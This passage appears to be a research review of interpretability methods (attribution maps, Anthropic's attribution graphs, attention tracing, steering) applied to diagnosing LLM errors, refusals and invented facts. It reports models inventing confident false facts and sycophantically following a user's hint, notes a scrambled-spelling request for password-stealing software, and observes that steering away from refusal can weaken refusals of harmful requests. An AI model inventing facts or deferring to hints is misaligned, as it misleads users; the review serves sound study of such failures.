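Two annotators sorted the usable failures into those that the word map alone explained, those that became clear only with the graph, and those that neither explained. The word map was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. An appendix covering 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH implies that the word map was enough in 34 (60%). If the same share held for all the usable failures, word maps explained about one in eight of the failures collected (0.21 × 0.60 ≈ 0.13). This figure is rough, partly because the rates in the table imply about 145 usable cases on those three benchmarks, not 57.

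"Explained" here means that an annotator could see a plausible fault in the map. On all four benchmarks, the most common fault was too little weight on relevant words, as with "commas". The opposite fault, too much weight on irrelevant words such as the "(a" in the programming task, also appeared often on EvalPlus and GAIA2, usually together with the first. Among 20 IFEval failures, 70% showed only the first fault, 5% showed only the second and 25% showed both. The proportions were similar when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

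Attribution methods don't show how much weight a word should get, so someone has to decide that before saying it got too little. In the comma case, Tan and colleagues criticise the small model in their main text for giving "commas" no weight against writing a comma. In an appendix that compares attribution methods, they credit AttnLRP with giving high importance to the same word in the same prompt. Both could be true if the word pushed the model *towards* a comma. The fault would then be more like priming than neglect, and the fix would differ. Emphasising the instruction might help a model that neglects it, while a model primed by the word might do better with an instruction that never mentions commas.

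The annotators often disagreed. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on a failure's outcome group in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases, and on the type of fault in 39%, 40% and 58% respectively. Two people choosing uniformly at random among three labels would agree a third of the time. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for outcomes and 83% for faults, but these figures come from only 34 and 24 cases, so they are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more. People can evidently learn to read the maps the same way, but this doesn't show that their reading is right.

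Comparing models of different sizes provides some better evidence. On the IFEval failures, the instruction carried no weight against the error in Qwen3-0.6B, but clearly did in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Where the larger models still made the mistake, the weights hardly changed with size. Part of this follows from arithmetic. The scores roughly add up to the gap between the right and wrong tokens, so a model that now prefers the right token must have more weight against the wrong one somewhere, though not necessarily on the instruction.

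Tan and colleagues also tracked failures from an early fine-tuning checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, across 12 later checkpoints. The gap in favour of the wrong token shrank steadily. The word scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the model came to rely less on continuing its own earlier words. But the researchers had selected cases that the first checkpoint got wrong, so some improvement was likely whatever the cause.

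Word maps and graphs explained failures least often in mathematics. In the first round of annotation, only 5 of 16 MATH cases received a fault label, compared with 18 of 21 on IFEval. In one of the unexplained cases, Qwen3-0.6B had to calculate 1.0175^20. It wrote "1.4" and then 0, but the answer begins 1.41. Word scores can show that the model used the number 1.0175, but not where the multiplication went wrong. The graphs don't help much either, because each node is a whole layer's state at one position, and the relevant calculation may happen in a few neurons within it.

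In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the special marker that opens every text, and very little came from the reasoning in the prompt. Such markers get large scores so regularly that the researchers leave them out when scaling the word maps. This makes the maps easier to read but hides this kind of failure. The researchers also looked for recurring types among the 23 cases that the word maps didn't explain and found no clean grouping, which suggests that the diagnosis would be hard to automate.

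In the study's main causal test, masking about two top-scoring tokens moved the model away from its error. The test compared three attribution methods but did not include randomly chosen tokens, so it is hard to say how much of the effect depended on finding the right ones. Tan and colleagues suggest using the maps to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. That seems sensible because the engineer finds out straight away whether the new wording works, so it doesn't matter much if the map highlighted that part for the wrong reason.

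### What feature graphs cover, and what they cost

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace influence between labelled features, also work only some of the time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify. It isn't comparable with the one in eight above, because their prompts were not a sample of failures and "satisfying" is their own judgement. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

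When the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours. Follow-up experiments can take longer. A team with 100 failures might need 100 to 200 hours to explain about 25 of them, assuming that unsuccessful graphs take as long to read as successful ones and that the failures are no harder to explain than the prompts in the study. This estimate excludes training the transcoder.

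The yield is low partly because the transcoder misses some of what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph represents what is missing as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops there. In a sample graph from the smaller 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the other 39% started in error nodes.

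Attribution graphs tend to explain less when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Engineers often want to debug strange prompts, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

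The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes a model makes a mistake because a feature was inactive when it should have been active. For example, the missing feature might be one that normally leads the model to say it can't answer. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and an engineer has to guess which one matters. Comparing the prompt with a similar one that the model handles correctly can help narrow this down.

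An explanation of one failure may also be hard to apply to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder represented the pattern with many narrower features. They group related features by hand to get around this, but the labels can be wrong. Even for addition problems, where they could check a feature against every possible sum, they had mislabelled several features from example texts alone. One feature they took to mean "the sum ends in 5" in fact responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer ideas, such as different kinds of refusal, to be less reliable.

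### Why did the model look there?

The first attribution graphs took each attention head's pattern as given, so for some prompts they left out the step that most needed explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt connected the earlier "Sally" to the output but didn't show why the model had picked out that word.

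The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model chose option B, 1945, and the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified B as correct. This gap is serious for anyone studying sycophancy. Lindsey and colleagues examined a case in which the model used a user's hint to reach an answer, and they could not explain why it had attended to the hint.

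Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a partial fix. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the state at the current position, called the query, with the state at each earlier position, called the key. Before the softmax step, the resulting score is a product of the two states. If SAEs have split both states into features, the score splits into pairs as well:

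attention score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × match between them) + terms for bias and error

The match is a fixed number for each pair of features in a given head. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A second calculation shows how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. An engineer can trace an important connection to the heads that contributed most to it, and then to the pairs of features that determined where those heads attended.

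In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the earlier "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attend. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to "correct answer" features. When they suppressed those features on option B and added them to option A or C, the model's answer changed.

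The fix explains the score at each position, but how much a head attends to a position also depends on the scores at the other positions. A head may attend to a user's opinion mainly because nothing else in the prompt scored highly, and an engineer still has to check for that by hand. Another drawback is that Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer in place of transcoders, so the influence of one feature on another through an MLP layer is no longer linear, and the graph may describe only the exact prompt that produced it.

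### Important parts can look unimportant

Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads to change its answer in the Aunt Sally experiment. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts doing so. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It can make a part look unimportant when an engineer removes it, because another part takes over its function.

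Self-repair can also happen inside a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a head that divides its attention among three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first two positions hold the value 1 and the third holds 0, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the score for either of the first two positions is removed, the softmax gives all its weight to the other and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores are removed.

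Methods based on slopes have the same blind spot. For a position's attention score,

slope = its weight × (its value − the weighted average of all the values)

Here the slope for the first position is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so it gets no credit even though it supplied half of the answer. Similarly, if a user states a wrong opinion twice in one message, both copies may get little credit for the output of a head that attends to them, even though together they could account for all of it.

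Edin and colleagues found that this kind of self-repair was common. Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass, one of which recomputes the attention weights to be more evenly spread. If the weights became 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the average value would be 0.9 and the slope would no longer be zero. On seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, GIM gave more faithful results than five other gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and AttnLRP. The tasks were mostly classification, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, so it is unclear how much GIM would help with longer answers.

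### Planted evidence

Researchers seldom know which words a model really used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, got around this by planting the evidence themselves. They hid a sentence giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin" in a long, unrelated text, and asked the model for the password at the end. Once they had checked that the answer was right, they measured how much of the attribution had gone to the parts of the prompt that should matter:

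hit ratio = score on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question / total score

Most of the tests used Llama-2-7B, an older open model, with seven attribution methods, including gradient times input. Even in short texts, more than half of the total attribution score went to irrelevant words. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score. At 10,000 tokens, irrelevant text could receive more than 90% of the total.

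The hit ratio is a severe measure for long texts. Suppose 50 relevant tokens score 10 each and 9,950 irrelevant ones score 0.5 each. The irrelevant tokens then hold 4,975 of the 5,475 points, or 91%, even though the 50 highest scores are all on the relevant tokens. The actual errors were less harmless than this. In an example that Zhang and colleagues show, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the", so some of these would also rank too high. They did not test AttnLRP, so their result doesn't directly undermine the maps that Tan and colleagues made, but it is a reason to be careful with the GAIA2 ones, whose prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

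Without planted evidence to check against, researchers usually test an attribution method by removing or keeping words according to their scores and measuring how much the output changes. One version of this test, which uses each word's score as its chance of staying in the prompt, can be misleading. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method with generally higher scores will keep more of the prompt. On a 100-word prompt, a method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 60 words, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20. The first may reproduce the original output better simply because the model receives more of the prompt.

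Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.25 and 0.49 into 0.5 and 0.7, which raises their average from 0.37 to 0.6 without changing the order of the words. With this correction, Huang and Chan's new attribution method did well on Llama and Mistral models when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method dominated when the test kept them.

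Zhang and colleagues also propose an attribution method, as do Edin and colleagues, and each method does well in its inventors' tests. That is understandable, since people build methods to fix faults they have found. But the tests differ in their models, tasks and ways of removing words, so an engineer can't combine the results into one ranking. An engineer would be safer planting a known cause in prompts like the ones that failed and checking whether the chosen method finds it.

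### When more than one explanation fits

Two graphs can explain the same output by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues used separate transcoders for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the resulting graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The shorter cross-layer graph leaves out this mutual strengthening, so it misdescribes the mechanism if the original model really works this way.

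Researchers also have to choose how heavily to prune the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, a looser one left 236, and a stricter one left 27. From the looser setting to the stricter one, a measure of how completely the graph accounts for its most important nodes fell from 0.87 to 0.58. None of these graphs is the single correct explanation, and the one small enough to fit on a page leaves out the most.

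Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' accuracy by making the same change to the original model and to the simplified copy behind the graph, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

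### Attributions as hypotheses

Researchers who use these graphs have a good reply to much of this criticism. Lindsey and colleagues say that a graph gives hypotheses about the original model, which they test by changing features in that model. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time, but it needn't mislead anyone who runs the test.

In the researchers' simplest example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answers "Austin". The graph suggested that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, though it also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any tests. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features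 with California features from another prompt, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than showing that an answer changes when a word is missing, because the hypothesis predicted which wrong answer would appear.

Some interventions are less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, try the change at different layers and keep the layer with the largest effect, which gives a hypothesis several chances to succeed. Their technique also holds earlier layers at the altered values, so some of the agreement between graph and model is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

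Even a correct explanation may not help someone find a bug. The annotators who worked with Tan and colleagues already knew the wrong token and its replacement, so their labels can't show whether attributions help people find bugs. Lindsey and colleagues believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this a subjective answer and did not run a blinded comparison. A fair test would give the same faulty model to two groups of engineers, show only one group the attributions, and count the faults each group finds and repairs.

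Treating attributions as hypotheses also doesn't help engineers find explanations that the attributions leave out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find dangerous reasoning in a model should reduce suspicion only slightly, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed it. Similarly, an engineer who finds no trace of the user's opinion in the graph of a suspiciously agreeable answer should be only slightly less suspicious that the opinion influenced it.

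## Can attribution show why a model invents facts?

The best-known answer comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the study, the model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch that default off. The model invents an answer when a name activates these features but the model lacks the fact the user wants. This explanation identifies a specific fault, which engineers can test by turning features up and down.

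### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue. In training text, such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport, so a guess is the natural continuation. When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Post-training had evidently added something that blocks the guess, and Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to look for it.

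In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. These features also respond when an assistant corrects a user's premise or admits that it lacks information. Some of their input came from features that are active on almost any chat message, which is why the researchers describe refusal as the default. The rest came from "unfamiliar name" features, whose input came from the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. The network seems to treat every name as unfamiliar unless something else intervenes.

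When prompted about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. To find out why, the researchers traced back from the "can't answer" features they had already found in the Batkin prompt. Features specific to Michael Jordan had activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

### A familiar name without the fact

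Lindsey and colleagues then looked at a real mistake. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer when they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.

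Weakly suppressing refusal can be enough to make a model answer, because refusing and answering compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal gets 3 units of support from the chat format and 2 from an unfamiliar name, while answering gets 4. The model refuses, 5 to 4. If the name is instead half-familiar and this removes 2 units from refusal, the model answers, 4 to 3, whether or not it has the fact.

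The researchers tested the account by changing the features in the original model:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" features up | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | "Known answer" features up | An invented answer |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
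| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Unfamiliar name" features up | No refusal |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | "Known answer" features far down | Declines |

Four of the five results match the account's predictions. The exception is that turning up the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

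The evidence comes from very few prompts. Two, about Batkin and Batson, support the claim that unfamiliar names leave the refusal in place. One, about Jordan, supports the claim that a familiar name removes it, and one, about Karpathy, supports the explanation of the mistake. The researchers present such cases as proof that a mechanism exists, and they acknowledge that they chose cases where their tools worked. The cases don't show what share of Claude 3.5 Haiku's inventions comes from misplaced recognition.

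Another possible explanation in the Karpathy case is that the model may have stored the titles of some of his papers but failed to retrieve one. Its wrong answer doesn't rule this out. If the model gave a more famous title instead of a correct one it had stored, the fault lies in recall, and making it decline would keep it from giving a fact it has. Asking for his papers in several other ways would help show whether it had stored any of their titles.

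### Recognition features in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between, then scored every feature of a set of SAEs:

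separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. Reversing the subtraction scores how well a feature detects unknown names. To avoid picking a feature that worked only for basketball players, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. The top "unknown" feature in the smaller model responded to "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

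The researchers then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made it refuse to answer nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

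These results support the claim that recognition affects refusal, but they differ from the Claude results on which features matter most. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, turning up the "known answer" features made the model invent answers, while turning up the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it refuse. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature had a strong effect and the "known" feature a weak one. This fits the account poorly, because the account uses the "known" features to explain invented facts. However, the two studies used different models, features and steering strengths. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the model's running state, far outside normal operation.

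Their most useful addition is evidence that recognizing a name affects the model's recall of facts about it. Some attention heads carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced their attention to it, and adding the "known" feature increased it. So besides triggering a refusal, the "unknown" feature may keep the model from recalling facts it has learned. That would be a serious drawback to turning the feature up to prevent hallucination.

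The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, yet their features could also be used to steer the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training reuses a recognition mechanism built during pretraining. This is consistent with Claude's replies about Batkin, where it guessed in plain text but apologized in a chat.

### Recognition without refusal

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the evidence to Polish, using twelve chat models from four families and 1,440 names of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 240 of them invented. In every family, a probe on the model's state at the end of the question could distinguish real names from invented ones. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, ever spontaneously refused to answer.

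In that model, Brzezinka found a single direction for familiarity that could raise or lower the refusal rate. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised the rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing towards "familiar" lowered it on unknown names from 73% to zero. This is cleaner than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, where pushing worked well only one way. The result comes from one model and a small set of names, with 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented ones in each category.

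The familiarity signal also transferred between Polish and English. In six models, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same names, and vice versa. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their performance. On names they had not seen, they kept 98% to 100% in Bielik, a family of Polish models, but only 74% to 93% in two Gemma-4 models. Because the names were the same in both languages, this shows that recognition doesn't depend much on the language of the surrounding question, but not that a model recognises a translated name.

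The other eleven models are at least as informative, because they recognised names but their answers didn't reflect it. Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), found that Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes and refused only twice, with both refusals coming from the largest model. Yet a simple measure of the models' internal activity ranked a randomly chosen well-known name as more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one at least 95% of the time.

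Even in Gemma-4-12B, familiarity did not fully explain when the model declined to answer. Among unfamiliar athletes, it barely predicted which ones the model would decline to discuss. A probe on later layers predicted that much better, so something between recognition and reply also affected the decision. Models also differ widely in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on little-known people and found that one group often declined while another always produced a confident biography.

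The same invented biography can have two different causes, which call for different fixes. In Claude's answer about Karpathy, recognition seems to have misfired, so a better detector of unfamiliar names might have helped. Bielik already detects unfamiliar names well, but that signal did not lead it to refuse. It would need training that connects the signal to its replies, or outside software that reads the signal and looks up unfamiliar names before the model answers.

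### Where answering is the default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B works the opposite way from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kazei asked the model 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions written to cover events after its training data ended. On older facts, it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. For example, it named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft as president of the United States from 1909 to 1913.

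This pattern suggests that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and declines mainly when a question looks recent. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to the behaviour in Anthropic's account. Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. That seems plausible, but the models also differ in their pretraining and design, and nobody has tested this by changing only the post-training.

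Kazei also tested whether a model's internal state contains information about an upcoming refusal that isn't obvious from the question. This matters because a probe could do well just by detecting a year such as 2025. Kazei trained probes to distinguish refusals from wrong answers using the state just before the first word of the reply, then compared them with simple classifiers that used only the question's text and labels such as its subject.

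On Qwen3-1.7B, always guessing "wrong answer" would be right 73.2% of the time. The best text-only classifier reached 82.0% and the probe 89.4%. The probe therefore beat constant guessing by 16.2 points, but the question alone accounts for more than half of that gain, and the model's internal state adds the other 7.4 points. The internal state added 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's gain is within the variation between test splits, though it was 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. So two of the models carry information about an upcoming refusal beyond what the question text provides, and the result for the third depends on the questions.

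### Turning inventions into refusals

Kazei then tried to stop Qwen3-1.7B from inventing facts by pushing its internal state in the "refusal" direction once, just before it began to reply. The test used 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. With a push almost as large as the state itself, 97% of the new replies opened with words typical of the model's refusals, such as "As of", but only 30% of the replies were real refusals. Doubling the push raised the share with these openings to 100% but didn't change the share of real refusals.

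In one example, the model was asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*. The correct answer is Jacques Audiard, but the model originally named Luis Llosa. After the intervention, its response began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which was also an invented answer.

A much simpler method worked about as well as pushing the model along the internal direction. Kazei forced the reply to start with a chosen word, without changing the internal state. Starting with "As" produced real refusals in 37% of cases, and starting with "No" produced them in 27%. With only 30 questions, these differences amount to two or three answers and mean little. Still, the similar results suggest that the push affects the first word and that the rest of the reply follows from it as usual.

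The push also damaged good answers. Of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, 17 stayed correct and 9 became wrong. The push had produced 9 refusals on the 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At these rates, if a model got equal numbers right and wrong, a developer who used the push would lose 13 correct answers for every 9 inventions it stopped.

Results for Gemma 2 2B were somewhat better. Pushes no larger than the state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. A push about six times the size of the state raised this to 87%. These figures are also a reason to be cautious about the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues reported in the same model. They counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, and a reply can contain such a phrase and still invent an answer.

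Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3-4B using pairs of questions that differed only in one phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. They calculated a direction for missing knowledge from 64 such pairs, and did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Adding the direction for missing knowledge in some middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented things, but also more questions that it should have answered.

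The three directions overlapped, so steering with one also affected the other kinds of refusal. A developer who wanted a model to attempt more factual questions might therefore make it more likely to help with harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that the "can't answer" features respond to false premises as well as to missing information.

Kazei also looked for a feature specific to inventing facts. An SAE with 32,768 features contained one that was active on every refusal and promoted the word "As". The features most associated with wrong answers represented only topics, phrasings and the formatting of an attempted answer. One possible explanation is that a model inventing a fact is answering as it normally does, but without the fact it needs, so there may be no separate feature for invention to remove.

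The search covered one SAE at one layer, and that SAE captured only about half of the variation in the model's states, so such a feature could exist elsewhere. Another limitation is that Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, although a second AI grader with web search agreed with 87% of the grades. An automated check of the 400 recent questions also flagged 22 with a wrong reference answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. These limitations would not easily explain why forcing a single word matched the effect of steering.

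### Which false answer comes out?

Both kinds of default concern whether a model answers at all, not why it gives one false answer rather than another. In the Batkin experiment, turning up the "known answer" features stopped the model from refusing, and it named a seemingly random sport. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude named the ImageNet paper because both the paper and Karpathy are associated with deep learning. This is a sensible guess, but their experiments didn't test it. They tested only why the model answered.

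DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays show the same gap. The model may have recognised Kalai's name without having his date of birth, which would explain why it answered. It gave three different dates, so it was probably not retrieving one stored wrong date.

Holmen's case is harder for the account to explain, because a chat model that declines by default should have declined to describe an obscure private citizen. Perhaps that version of ChatGPT answered by default, or perhaps his earlier searches made his name look familiar. Either would explain why it wrote a biography, but not why it included a murder.

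How often a model invents facts also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains "Bolo-03459", and counted replies such as "Scorpius" as hallucinations. The questions covered 15 relations, such as the one between an object and its constellation. For some relations, a single linear formula approximately converts the model's internal state for any subject into its state for the answer. The better such a formula fitted a relation, the more often the models invented answers, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

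One explanation is that when a relation follows a general formula, the model can produce a plausible answer even for a subject it has never seen, while other relations require a specific memory. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 relations, but it suggests that an unfamiliar name doesn't by itself determine whether a model will decline to answer. The model may decline one question about that name and invent an answer to another.

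Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, offer an explanation for the content itself. They argue that a strong association can overpower the rest of the prompt. In their example, a question about the less famous Elon Ganor contains "Elon" and "tech", which together pull the model towards Elon Musk. In another, the meaning "money" begins to compete with "river" at layer 15 and has won by layer 28. They summarise the competition with a score:

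score = strength of the correct pathways / strength of all active pathways

If the correct pathways have a total strength of 2 and the misleading ones 6, the score is 2/8 = 0.25. Models with lower scores hallucinated more, with a correlation of −0.863. But some of this correlation comes from how the score is defined. The researchers need to know the right answer to decide which pathways are correct, and a model that gives a wrong answer will usually have strong pathways leading to that answer. The correlation also doesn't show that strengthening the correct pathway would fix the answer.

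Fame alone is a poor predictor of which wrong name a model will give. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models a choice between scientists, only one of whom met the conditions in the question. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have produced more. In one GPT setting, errors fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The study suggests that the errors come from more specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and a particular university or prize. This explanation is compatible with the Elon example, but it is inferred from behaviour. Nobody has yet removed such an association inside a model and shown that the right name replaces the wrong one.

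### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on whether a wrong fact stored in a model can be fixed by finding where it is stored and editing it there. The paper compared the places where facts seemed to be stored with the places where editing them worked, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly.

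The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact. This is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. They then restored a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded how much of the probability came back, which they call the tracing effect.

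To edit a fact, they used a method called ROME, which changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new, deliberately false answer. They measured success as

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are for the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should score higher at layers with a strong tracing effect.

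Edits were not more successful at the layers where tracing appeared to locate a fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. An engineer would have done just as well by ignoring the tracing results and always editing the same early-to-middle layer.

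This is partly because the edits worked at almost every layer. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other versions of the task. In the one most like causal tracing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even when noise was added to the subject. Tracing predicted success in that version, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

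A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), examines the converse question of whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. The GPT-J results give a reason for doubt, because if an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there. Researchers who confirm an attribution by changing the part it identified therefore also need to check whether changing other parts has the same effect.

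Kazei's steering experiments raise the same problem for refusals. Kazei found three "refusal" directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one from a probe, one from an SAE feature and one by searching directly for the vector that best produced a refusal's opening words. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet steering with any one of them made most wrong answers open like a refusal. Random directions of the same size had much less effect, so the choice of direction matters. But steering successfully with one of the three doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it declines on its own.

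## Do internal features that predict wrong answers cause them?

Kazei found no feature specific to inventing facts in Qwen3-1.7B, but other researchers report finding features or neurons that cause errors in other models. They usually start by looking for parts of the network that are more active when the model is wrong. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a part can be more active during errors without contributing to them.

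Suppose half of a model's questions are about chemistry, and it gets 40% of those wrong but only 10% of the others. A feature that is active on all the chemistry questions and no others will be active for 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Researchers usually measure how well a feature predicts wrong answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and the chemistry feature gives 0.7, but turning the feature off would not add to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

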